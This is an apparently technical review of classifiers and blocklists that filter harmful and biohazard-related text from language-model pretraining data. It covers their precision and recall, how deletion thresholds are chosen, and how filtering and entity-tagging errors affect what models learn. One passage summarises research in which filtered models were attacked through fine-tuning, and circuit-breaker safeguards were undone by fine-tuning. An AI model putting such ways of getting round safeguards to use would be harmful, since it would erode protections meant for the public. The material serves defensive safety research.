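Recall alone can't show whether a filter is good, since one that gave every page a 5 would have 100% recall in both columns. The team's table omits precision, but the team notes that the combined filter often scored safe pages too high.

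### The 2026 audit of the SafeLM classifier

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, measured precision when they used the released classifier on part of Olmo 3's training mix. They had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, score some of the flagged documents again:

| Classifier's score | Share of all documents | Claude's verdict on a sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 85% deserved a lower score |
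| 4 | 1.0% | 98% deserved a lower score |
| 5 | 1.0% | 97.3% deserved a lower score |

Of the 975 sampled documents with a score of 5, Claude confirmed 26 (2.7%) as severe and considered 61% benign, with a score of 0 or 1. Typical false positives were WHOIS lookups (records of who registered a web address), piracy keywords, search-engine spam, safety data sheets and source code.

Some of these mistakes have likely causes. WHOIS records can contain names and addresses, and the scoring rules gave a 5 for disclosing personal data. A safety data sheet lists the ways a chemical can burn or poison people, so it shares much of its vocabulary with instructions for causing harm. The classifier's training mix included no collections of code.

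Minder and colleagues treated every document with a score of 3 or higher as harmful. According to Claude's verdicts, at least three-fifths of those documents should have scored below 3. The team's main method added a short moral reflection to each document, so a false positive only put an unnecessary comment in a harmless text. But the team also trained a comparison model that didn't learn from any of these documents, which excluded 5.5% of the training tokens.

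The audit can't show how many severe documents the classifier missed, because Claude only checked documents with a score of 3 or higher. Severe documents in that range made up roughly 0.04% of the corpus. If 1 in 2,500 of the documents below 3 were also severe, the classifier would have missed about half of all severe documents. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 documents scoring below 3 would probably contain no severe ones.

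The auditor, Claude, was also a language model, and Minder and colleagues don't report comparing its verdicts on these documents with human ones. GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the classifier's training data, may be stricter than Claude, in which case some of the apparent errors are disagreements between the two models. Having GPT-4o-mini score the same 975 documents would show how many. But a difference in strictness is unlikely to explain why source code and search-engine spam got the highest score. The sample size isn't a serious concern either, since with 975 documents the true share that Claude would confirm is probably between 2% and 4%.

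The audit is consistent with the original test. Maini and colleagues mainly measured recall on web pages, while Minder and colleagues measured precision on a more varied corpus. A classifier can find two-thirds of the pages that deserve a score of 3 or higher and still be wrong about most of the pages it flags.

### HarmFormer

HarmFormer, a filter from Microsoft, was also trained on language-model labels, but its developers first checked the labelling model against experts. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) classify pages as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. A topical page discusses a harmful subject without promoting it, such as a history of riots or a tutorial on ethical hacking. None of the five categories is specifically about weapons, so HarmFormer is also broader than a filter for dangerous knowledge.

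The team used GPT-4o with a deliberately broad prompt to screen a million pages from Common Crawl, and it selected about 50,000. The team chose pages on each harmful topic from these and added some unrelated pages, for a total of 491. Two in-house specialists labelled every page independently, then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

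The team then wrote a more precise prompt for GPT-4o, which identified toxic pages with 87% precision and 79% recall against the experts' labels. These figures may be too high, because the team refined the prompt using its results on the same labelled pages. Those pages also exclude most toxic pages that the broad first prompt missed, so these misses don't lower the recall. In an earlier check, the broad prompt caught all of about 200 harmful pages, but the team had found them by searching the web for the topics, which probably favours obvious cases.

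The labels depended heavily on the model used. With the same prompt and pages, recall was 55% for Gemini 2 Flash, 23% for Gemma 2 27B and 3% for a Llama model trained to reason. The team had written the prompt for GPT-4o, so this isn't a fair ranking of the models. But a developer who replaces GPT-4o with a cheaper labelling model could end up with a very different filter.

GPT-4o labelled three million pages with this prompt. The team selected about a quarter of a million for training and testing, and left out most of the safe ones to balance the classes. HarmFormer itself has only 149 million parameters and reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Its test labels came from the same GPT-4o prompt as its training labels. The table compares the two tests, with precision first and recall second:

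| Toxic pages | GPT-4o prompt against experts | HarmFormer against the GPT-4o prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.44 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| Any toxic content | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

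The figures in the last column measure how closely HarmFormer's labels match GPT-4o's. For self-inflicted harm, GPT-4o also flagged 88% of the pages that HarmFormer flagged, but the experts agreed with only 59% of GPT-4o's flags. If that rate holds for the pages in HarmFormer's test, HarmFormer's true precision in this category is between 52% and 64%. This estimate is rough because the expert set contained only 12 toxic pages about self-inflicted harm.

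Most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages that report a hateful or violent incident without endorsing it. GPT-4o also mislabeled pages of this kind. When GPT-4o labels a news report as toxic and HarmFormer makes the same mistake, the test counts HarmFormer's answer as correct.

Mendu and colleagues also tested HarmFormer on 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had labelled. Its recall was 84%, but its precision fell to 64%, and it flagged about a fifth of the harmless texts. Its F1 score (0.73) was still better than those of Perspective (0.66) and Llama Guard 3 with examples in its prompt (0.70). Toxic texts made up 31% of that set, whereas the team estimates that 2% to 4% of pages in web corpora are toxic. If 4% of texts were toxic and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 14%. The real figure could be higher, because ordinary web pages may be easier to recognise as harmless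 than the texts in OpenAI's set.

### What developers disclose about their filters

Developers of widely used models often publish less about their filters than these research teams do. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists CBRN among the content that the company filtered out with its Moderation API (a service that flags harmful text) and safety classifiers. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters for these two models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company also cut several biology datasets to about half their size. These accounts of the filtering give no threshold or error rate.

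A filter's accuracy can change when it is reused on different data. The gpt-oss training data concentrated on science, mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so the filter may have a different precision on it than on GPT-4o's data.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers filtering in one sentence of its pretraining section, which lists "unwanted or unsafe utterances" as one of three reasons for it. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure form for the European Union, is slightly more specific. It says the filtering may cover pornographic and violent content and child sexual abuse material, but it doesn't mention weapons knowledge, name a classifier or give an error rate. The form requires only a general description of how the company removes illegal content, so Google could fill it in without measuring how well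 its filters work.

Other developers rely on someone else to filter their data. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model, says its dataset providers applied standard "quality and safety filtering". The steps it names are deduplication, language identification and boilerplate removal, none of which is a check for dangerous content. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes more direct checks, which block web addresses and then apply text and image classifiers, but its description doesn't include their error rates.

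Developers may have tested their filters without publishing the results, and they have good reasons to keep a blocklist or a set of hazardous examples secret. Publishing a filter's precision and recall would reveal much less than publishing either of those. O'Brien and colleagues published the share of documents that a version of their filter removed, and developers already publish comparable error rates for finished models. Reflection, for example, reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

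## How a threshold turns scores into deletions

After a classifier scores a corpus, its developers must choose the score at which deletion starts. The decision-theoretic threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and using it requires calibrated scores. Two common substitutes, maximising F1 and deleting a fixed share of the corpus, require only a good ranking.

### Weighing a lost document against a miss

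Suppose a document has a probability p of being hazardous. Let L be the cost of losing a harmless document and M the cost of missing a hazardous one. Then

expected cost of deleting = (1 − p) × L

expected cost of keeping = p × M

Deleting is cheaper when (1 − p) × L is less than p × M, which rearranges to

p > L / (L + M)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If keeping a harmful document is 99 times as bad as deleting a harmless one, the threshold is 0.01, and the developer should delete even documents that are 98% likely to be harmless. Only the ratio matters, so the developer doesn't have to put an absolute number on how bad either mistake is. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can have bad consequences too. Elkan's example is a large credit card payment, which a bank may be right to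 refuse even if it is probably legitimate.

In the bank's case, the cost of a mistake depends on the size of the payment. The harm from a mistake also varies between documents. Deleting the only clear explanation of a vaccine technique is worse than deleting one of fifty copies, and failing to delete a complete protocol is worse than failing to delete a vague hint. The rule also adds up the harm from each document separately, which is wrong if a model can learn a method from a single surviving copy. So one threshold for a whole corpus is an approximation even when the scores are perfect.

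The p in the rule is a true probability. Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 0.01 for a classifier that was trained on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents and now runs on a corpus where 1 document in 1,000 is hazardous. By the base-rate correction, a document that scores 0.01 has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of being hazardous, and one that scores 0.91 has a 1% chance. If the developer applies the threshold to the raw scores, the documents scoring between 0.01 and 0.91 will be deleted, although they should stay because their chance of being hazardous is below the developer's 1% cutoff.

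If the scores at least rank documents correctly, Elkan recommends finding the equivalent threshold by experiment. Here the developer would label documents at several scores and look for the score at which 1% are hazardous.

A common alternative is to change the training examples so that 0.5 becomes the right threshold. For a target threshold p, Elkan's formula multiplies the number of harmless examples by p / (1 − p), which for 0.01 leaves one in 99. Similarly, Maini and colleagues gave unsafe texts 100 times the weight of safe ones. Elkan advises against this and recommends training on the data as they are, then choosing a threshold for the resulting probabilities based on how serious each kind of error is. That also lets a developer change the threshold later without training a new classifier.

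### Maximising F1

F1 contains no costs, but a developer who picks the threshold with the highest F1 has implicitly chosen some. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × hazardous documents deleted / (all documents deleted + all hazardous documents)

Deleting one more document adds 2p to the top of this fraction, on average, and 1 to the bottom. F1 therefore rises only if 2p is greater than the current F1, and the best stopping point is

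p = best F1 / 2

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that when scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1. A filter with a best F1 of 0.6 therefore gets a threshold of 0.3, which is right if a miss is 2.3 times as harmful as a lost document. A weaker filter for the same material, with a best F1 of 0.1, gets a threshold of 0.05, which is right if a miss is 19 times as harmful. A miss does the same harm in both cases, and the implied ratio changes only because the second classifier is worse.

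Lipton and colleagues also show that a classifier that can't separate the classes at all gets its highest F1 by flagging everything. A data filter with that threshold would delete the whole corpus. Switching to another measure won't necessarily help. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) proposes one whose best threshold is half the precision instead of half the F1, but neither precision nor F1 depends on how harmful a miss is.

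F1 is attractive because it doesn't require calibration. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that scores only need to rank documents correctly, since a developer can try every threshold on labelled data. But the labelled data must have the same base rate of hazardous documents as the corpus. A threshold that maximises F1 on a balanced test set will usually be far too low for a corpus where such documents are rare.

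### Deleting a fixed share

A developer can also ignore probabilities and delete a fixed share of the documents with the highest scores. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities. The developers trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, scored web pages with it, and deleted the top 5% in each language.

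The team had trained the classifiers on equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, so the scores were probably too high for ordinary web pages. A fixed share avoids that problem because it uses only the ranking. It also tells the developer in advance how many documents each language will lose. But the right number to delete depends on how many toxic pages there are. The table shows what a 5% cut does to 1,000 pages if the classifier ranks them perfectly:

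| Truly toxic pages | Toxic pages deleted | Harmless pages deleted | Toxic pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Real classifiers make additional mistakes in every row. It's hard to guess which row applies to which language. The Apertus team counted a training text as toxic if it scored above 0 on any of five scales, which covered violence and several kinds of bias. That definition is broad enough that more than 5% of pages might qualify in some languages. The team chose the version of each classifier that was most accurate on a balanced validation set, but that accuracy doesn't measure precision among the highest-scoring 5% of web pages.

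Labelling the pages that only just qualify for deletion would show what trade-off the threshold implies between keeping toxic pages and deleting harmless ones. If 30% of those pages were toxic in German and 2% in Polish, the threshold would make sense in German if keeping a toxic page were as bad as losing about two harmless ones, and in Polish only if it were as bad as losing 49. A developer would need some reason to think that toxic Polish text does so much more harm.

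### The Deep Ignorance blocklist

O'Brien and colleagues filtered text with a word list and a classifier. They trained language models on text filtered at several strengths, which makes it possible to compare thresholds by what the models learned. They started from two collections of scientific papers assembled by WMDP's creators. One holds 24,453 papers on the topics of WMDP's biology questions, and the other holds 66,360 papers on general biology. The papers in the first collection are called "proxy" papers because their contents stand in for more dangerous knowledge.

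To build the blocklist, the team used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 15,231 proxy papers and then classify each term as relevant or irrelevant to biological risk. The team kept terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in proxy papers. The remaining 6,178 terms still include "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly".

O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on two sets of documents:

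| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and rewritten versions of them | 58.3% | 98.0% |
| The same, plus web pages | 44.0% | 98.2% |

They conclude that the blocklist probably catches the vast majority of proxy documents. The test can't support this for web pages. Those in the second set came from a sample that the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any. This explains both changes in the table. The set gained 7,664 flagged pages, 1,027 of which Llama had labelled as proxy, and adding these numbers to the first row's counts gives exactly the second row's figures.

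The 98% therefore measures recall on papers and on lectures, exams and articles that a Llama model wrote from those papers. The model was told to keep all the technical terminology in the lectures and articles, which makes them easy to catch with a word list. A forum post that describes the same method in everyday words might contain none of the listed terms.

The sample is more informative about precision. Llama, which was prompted to choose the proxy label in borderline cases, labelled 8,538 of 74,865 flagged web pages, or 11.4%, as proxy documents. If the sample is representative and the labels are roughly right, nearly nine in ten web pages that the blocklist flags are harmless.

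### A threshold of 0.0105

To recover some of those harmless documents, the team trained a second-stage classifier based on ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small language model, and ran it only on what the blocklist had flagged. They say they set its threshold at 0.0105 because that removed about 5% of the late-stage data, so the score threshold was close to a fixed-share rule. The late-stage data consisted of 50 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instruction examples, which the models trained on after 500 billion tokens of web text.

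The team also tried a threshold of 0.5, which removed 2.02% of the late-stage documents, compared with 4.96% at 0.0105. About 59% of the documents deleted at the lower threshold therefore scored between the two thresholds, and a developer who required "more likely than not" would have kept them.

If 0.0105 were a calibrated probability, the cost rule would make it the right threshold when

M / L = (1 − 0.0105) / 0.0105 ≈ 94

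so that one miss costs as much as about 94 lost documents. That isn't an absurd price for text that might help someone build a biological weapon. But the team didn't derive the threshold from costs, and the scores may not be probabilities. Anthropic's researchers settled on 0.939 for a filter with a similar purpose, a sign that scores from different classifiers aren't comparable.

The filter's removal rate gives some indirect evidence about how this classifier's scores behave on web pages. At 0.5, the filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about 11% of those that the blocklist had flagged. Llama had labelled 11.4% of its sample as proxy. The classifier may have matched that rate because its training data included flagged web pages in their natural mix. If so, Llama would probably have cleared most of the extra web pages deleted at 0.0105. The match doesn't establish whether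 1% of pages that score 0.01 are proxy documents. Someone would have to label about 1,000 pages near that score to distinguish a rate of 1%, which would mean about ten proxy pages, from a rate of 0.1%, which would mean about one.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure either stage's accuracy on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. They published a few randomly chosen late-stage documents that the filter deleted at a threshold of 0.0105. These include a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about making compiled code harder to copy. The team thinks false positives are probably common and make up most of the deletions from StackExchange's programming and science forums.

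### What the models learned

The team trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on the same number of tokens. They tested proxy knowledge with two versions of WMDP's biology questions. The first is a multiple-choice test of the 868 questions left after removing 405 that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In the second, the model rates each possible answer separately, without seeing the others. Guessing gives about 25% on both.

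The table also includes MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. The label "Classifier" means the blocklist followed by the classifier. The paper's results table leaves out the model filtered at 0.5, but EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, reports that model's scores in its *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* model card.

| Filter on pretraining data | Filter on late-stage data | Proxy, multiple choice | Proxy, separate answers | MMLU |
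|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Classifier at 0.5 | Classifier at 0.5 | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% |
| Classifier at 0.0105 | Classifier at 0.0105 | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Blocklist only | Classifier at 0.0105 | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Classifier at 0.0105 | Blocklist only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

Averaged over the two proxy tests, filtering at 0.5 removed 41% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, filtering at 0.0105 removed 62%, and the blocklist alone removed 67%. The documents that scored above 0.5 were only about a ninth of the pretraining documents that the blocklist flagged, yet deleting them had about three-fifths of the blocklist's effect, so the classifier's ranking was clearly useful. But a good part of the effect came from documents that the classifier rated as unlikely to be proxy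 documents, which supports the team's decision to set the threshold well below 0.5.

The differences among the last four rows are too small to rank those filters. With 868 questions, each multiple-choice result has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the table has only one trained model per row. Before the late-stage training, the model whose data was filtered with the blocklist alone averaged 29.5% on the proxy tests, and the one whose data was filtered with the classifier at a threshold of 0.0105 averaged 29.1%. The classifier kept many documents that the blocklist alone would have removed, with no visible loss of protection.

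The blocklist removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the late-stage ones, but MMLU fell by less than two points. The small drop surprised O'Brien and colleagues, who now think that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. They found that L in the cost rule is small, at least on average and for abilities outside biology. But the average could hide a concentrated loss, because only four of MMLU's 57 topics are close to the filtered text. A 20-point fall in all four would lower the overall score by little more than one point.

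The harm from a missed document depends on what an attacker can do with the finished model. The team fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of proxy papers, and after 10,000 steps they still had less knowledge than the unfiltered model. The team also tried circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous topic. Fine-tuning quickly undid it, even on ordinary Wikipedia text. Filtering gave little protection when the relevant passage was in the prompt, and the filtered models then did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Keeping a document out of the training data therefore protects less if an attacker can find it and paste it into the prompt.

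Toxic text may call for a different threshold. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked two versions of Maini and colleagues' SafeLM, one of them trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered version was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. O'Brien's group suspects that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not against general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. If that's right, missing a toxic page does much less harm than missing a page of dangerous biology, and a toxicity filter should delete text only at higher probabilities. The models had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

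### Why the first stage limits recall

In a staged filter like this one, the second stage can only clear documents that the first stage flagged. So

overall recall = first-stage recall × share of the caught documents that the second stage also flags

If the blocklist catches 98% of proxy documents and the classifier confirms 90% of those, overall recall is 88%. If the blocklist catches only 70% of them on the web, overall recall can't exceed 70%, however good the classifier is. Lowering the classifier's threshold to zero makes the filter delete everything the blocklist flags, which is the same as using the blocklist alone.

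The blocklist flagged about 35 million pretraining documents and passed about 375 million, which the classifier never checked. Llama's labels suggest that about 3.9 million of the flagged documents are proxy documents. For recall on the web to reach 98%, at most about 1 in 4,700 of the passed documents could be proxy documents, and a small random check could not confirm a rate that low.

The first stage also raises the base rate for the second. By Llama's labels, proxy documents that the blocklist caught make up about 1% of all pretraining documents but 11% of the flagged ones. A classifier with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have a precision of about 16% at the first rate and 71% at the second. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the harmless documents that a biology blocklist flags look more like proxy documents than a recipe does. The scores need to be right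 for the documents that reach the classifier, so calibration on the whole corpus isn't enough.

### Why long documents are more likely to go

ModernBERT can read at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so O'Brien and colleagues split longer documents into chunks and deleted the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. This catches dangerous passages in the middle of long documents, but it also gives long harmless documents more chances to be wrongly deleted. With a 1% false positive rate per chunk, a harmless document with ten independent chunks has a 9.6% chance of deletion. Chunks from one document tend to resemble each other, so the real figure is probably between 1% and 9.6%. The pretraining documents averaged about 1,200 tokens and most of them probably fit in a single chunk, so the effect falls mainly on books, long papers and transcripts.

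The blocklist also removes longer documents more often, and the effect appears at much shorter lengths. Suppose listed terms occur at random in harmless biology writing, once every 2,000 words on average. A 1,000-word page then has a 9% chance of containing at least two, and a 10,000-word chapter has a 96% chance. The filter could therefore have removed a much larger share of text than of documents (8.4%), as C4's word list did.

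Calibrating the chunk scores wouldn't solve the problem, because a document's highest chunk score can understate the chance that the document contains something hazardous. If ten independent chunks each have a 1% chance of being hazardous, the document has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one hazardous chunk, but its highest score is still 0.01. A threshold of 0.0105 would keep that document and delete a one-chunk page with a 1.1% chance. A developer could instead calibrate scores for whole documents, separately for short and long ones. Another option is to delete only the flagged chunk, much as Dolma's pipeline deletes single sentences. This would lose less harmless text, but if the classifier recognised only one part of a dangerous protocol, the rest could stay in the corpus.

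## What the errors do to model knowledge and to its measurement

If an entity tagger links "Buffalo" to the wrong record, the model still learns from the text, but a researcher who counts mentions of Buffalo gets the wrong number. If a toxicity filter deletes a harmless page about Buffalo, the model never sees that page. Tagging errors therefore distort what researchers conclude about how models learn facts, while filtering errors change which facts a model can learn.

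### Counting the documents behind a fact

Researchers count mentions to estimate how often a fact must appear in training data before a model can recall it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, developed a method that later studies build on. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find the names, they ran DBpedia Spotlight over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The questions came from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. If a question named several entities, the team used the one that appeared most often with the answer.

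On TriviaQA, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 training documents mentioned both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Accuracy rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, and so did models whose prompt included the right Wikipedia paragraph, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves.

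The team checked the counts by reading one counted document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information, so precision was about 60%. Some failures came from wrong links, and others from documents that mention both entities without connecting them.

The team then tested whether training on these documents causes a model to answer correctly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then picked 100 questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). They deleted every document counted for those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few documents, but the second did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many.

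The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to control for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but shorter training would hurt those questions too. A third model, trained after deleting a random 30% of C4, would have separated the two effects. Still, a slight general decline is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Tagging errors may even have hidden part of the effect, because documents Spotlight missed stayed in the corpus.

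### What tagging noise does to the curve

A precision of 60% sounds too low for this kind of research, but it does little harm if the error rates are the same for every entity. The measured count is then always the same multiple of the true one:

measured count = true count × recall ÷ precision

On a logarithmic scale, this becomes

log(measured count) = log(true count) + log(recall ÷ precision)

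The last term is the same for every question, so it shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its slope. With 90% recall and 60% precision, every count is 1.5 times too high, and the accuracy plotted at 10,000 documents should be plotted at about 6,700. The gain would still be 10 points per tenfold increase.

Precision probably does vary between topics, though. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) had a language model judge whether web documents that matched keywords from exam questions supported the right answer. On average, about 22% of the matching documents did so for questions on world religions, but only 7% did for astronomy. Keyword matching is cruder than entity linking, but a similar difference could easily affect Spotlight's counts.

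If the errors in the log counts vary at random from one question to the next, they flatten the slope:

measured slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true log counts and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose the true log counts have a standard deviation of 1, which is a factor of ten, and the errors have one of 0.5, a factor of about three. The measured slope is then 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 times the true one. A real accuracy gain of 12.5 points per tenfold increase in count would be measured as 10. Averaging accuracy within ranges of counts, as Kandpal and colleagues did, doesn't fix this, because the errors also put some questions in the wrong range.

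Errors that depend on how famous an entity is can bend the curve. The table starts from a straight line, in which accuracy rises by exactly 10 points per tenfold increase, and applies two hypothetical kinds of error. In the third column, the tagger finds only 20% of the documents for the rarest facts, 50% for the next group and 80% for the other two. In the fourth, it finds all the documents but adds 90 false matches to every count.

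| True documents | Model's accuracy | Count with missed documents | Count with false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 2 | 100 |
| 100 | 35% | 50 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 800 | 1,090 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 8,000 | 10,090 |

With missed documents, the curve rises too slowly at the rare end, by about 7 points per tenfold increase in the measured count. With false matches it rises far too steeply there, by about 36 points, and a researcher might conclude that models suddenly begin to learn a fact at around 100 documents. Both kinds of error are plausible. Spotlight tends to assign an obscure person's mentions to a famous namesake, but it may also count unrelated text as mentions of an obscure film whose title is an ordinary phrase. The check of 300 documents gives a single average, which doesn't distinguish these cases. Reporting precision separately for rare and common facts would help to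 do so.

Shared errors can also make corpora look more alike than they are. Kandpal and colleagues found that the counts for TriviaQA questions ranked almost the same way in five corpora, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. They took this as a sign that more varied data would add little knowledge of rare facts. But Spotlight tagged all five corpora, and if it handles a name badly in one, it probably does so in the others.

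Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with a count of zero as probable linking errors, and zero has no logarithm in any case. Discarding these questions removes the rarest facts most often. If the tagger catches each relevant document with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, it misses all n of them with probability 0.4ⁿ. That removes 40% of the facts with one document, 16% of those with two, and only about 1% of those with five. The rare facts that remain may be those that texts state with full, standard names, which could also make them easier for a model to learn. Measured accuracy on rare facts would then be too high.

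### Names and comparisons in the 2026 studies

An entity's total count combines all its names, but a model may answer correctly about the entity under one name and not another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* using Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from an alternative name to the main article. They paired 14,672 facts with 30,560 names, keeping each fact's answer the same. The model Pythia-12B correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ but answered "actor" for Jack Back, his pseudonym. It also gave the correct sport for one footballer under his nickname but not under his formal name.

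In every class of model tested (13 models in all), changing the name changed whether the model answered correctly. Aliases and abbreviations mattered more than small spelling differences, which mattered least.

Nishida and colleagues used Spotlight to count an entity's total mentions and its mentions under the name used in the question. They correlated each count with accuracy, controlling for the other. For Pythia-12B and the main Wikipedia names, the correlation was 0.15 for total mentions and about zero for mentions under the name used. For alternative names, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.06. They infer that models share some knowledge between an entity's names.

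That is a reasonable reading, but tagging noise could produce some of the same pattern. Errors for individual names can partly cancel in the total, which would make the count for a single name noisier. When two related counts are used together to predict accuracy, the noisier one looks less important even if it matters just as much. The result also doesn't hold in every model. In OLMo 2 32B, the largest model with traceable data, the count for the particular name had the slightly stronger correlation overall (0.08 against 0.06).

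The rule about zeros left only 4,284 of the 30,560 cases (14%) in the analysis of the Pile, the public corpus behind Pythia. Every subject in the dataset has a Wikipedia page, and the Pile includes Wikipedia, so many of the zeros are probably tagging failures. Others are rare names that the corpus may not contain, since the rule also required at least one linked mention under the exact name in the question. Either way, the correlations describe only entities and names that Spotlight can recognise.

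Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, counted entities differently, by searching the training text for their names and adding up variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States". They repeated the count for the text that a model had seen by each checkpoint. Such a search can't separate Georgia the country from Georgia the state, but this matters less than it would for obscure people because the counts for different countries are often so far apart. China appears 441 million times in the corpus and Luxembourg 6.8 million times.

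Researchers asked language models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears more often in the corpus, but Brazil is the right answer. They then used a simple statistical model to predict the language models' choices from the two entities' frequencies, their order in the question and their true sizes, and dropped each factor in turn to see how much it mattered.

Small models with 163 million parameters went through three phases. They first favoured the more frequent entity, then whichever came first or last in the question, and finally the correct one. They reached the last phase when example comparisons made up 0.1% of the training data, but not when they made up 0.01%. OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters went through the phases in the same order, although the two smaller ones never learned to compare countries by area.

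Countries mentioned more often also tend to be larger, so a model that seems to follow frequency might be using information about size. Chan and colleagues therefore also asked which entity was smaller, a question for which the more frequent entity is usually the wrong answer. At the earliest checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in eight of the nine tasks of this kind.

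They also retrained small models on text in which all countries appeared about equally often. The frequency phase became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when the example comparisons were balanced too. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but selecting such text also changes its topics, for instance replacing pages on American politics with pages on fruit in Madagascar. Small models trained on ordinary text were still more accurate late in training when the right answer was the more frequent entity. A filter that removes more pages about some countries than others could therefore affect such comparisons even if it leaves plenty of pages about each, though none of these experiments tested a filter.

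### From a deleted page to a missing fact

The retraining test on C4 is good evidence that a model loses facts when their documents disappear. It is less informative about filters, because Kandpal and colleagues chose documents by fact and deleted all the ones they could find. A filter usually deletes only some of the documents that state a fact. If accuracy really rises by 10 points per tenfold increase, deleting a share d of them costs about

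10 × log₁₀(1 / (1 − d)) percentage points

C4's word list removed 7.6% of all pages and 42% of pages in African American English. If a fact lost 7.6% of the documents that state it, a model's score on that fact would fall by 0.3 points. The score would fall by 2.4 points if the fact lost 42% of its documents, and by 10 points if it lost 90%. Scattered mistakes should therefore do little harm to facts that many pages state.

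Systematic mistakes can do far more damage than random ones. If the name of a village or a medical condition contains a word on a blocklist, the filter deletes every page that uses the name, whether there are three or 10,000. Losing all 10,000 documents is much worse for the model than losing a random half of them.

A brief search found no experiment that traced a filter's known mistake to the pages it deleted and then to a fact that the trained model lacked. The experiments it did find tested whole filters, so their results combine the effects of correct and mistaken deletions.

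### Models trained on toxicity-filtered text

The early reference point is Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4, without its usual word list, and removed documents that Perspective API scored as toxic. Stricter filtering made the models less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. They then fine-tuned each model on question-answering datasets and compared the results with those of a model trained on unfiltered text:

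| Filter | Text kept | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, threshold 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
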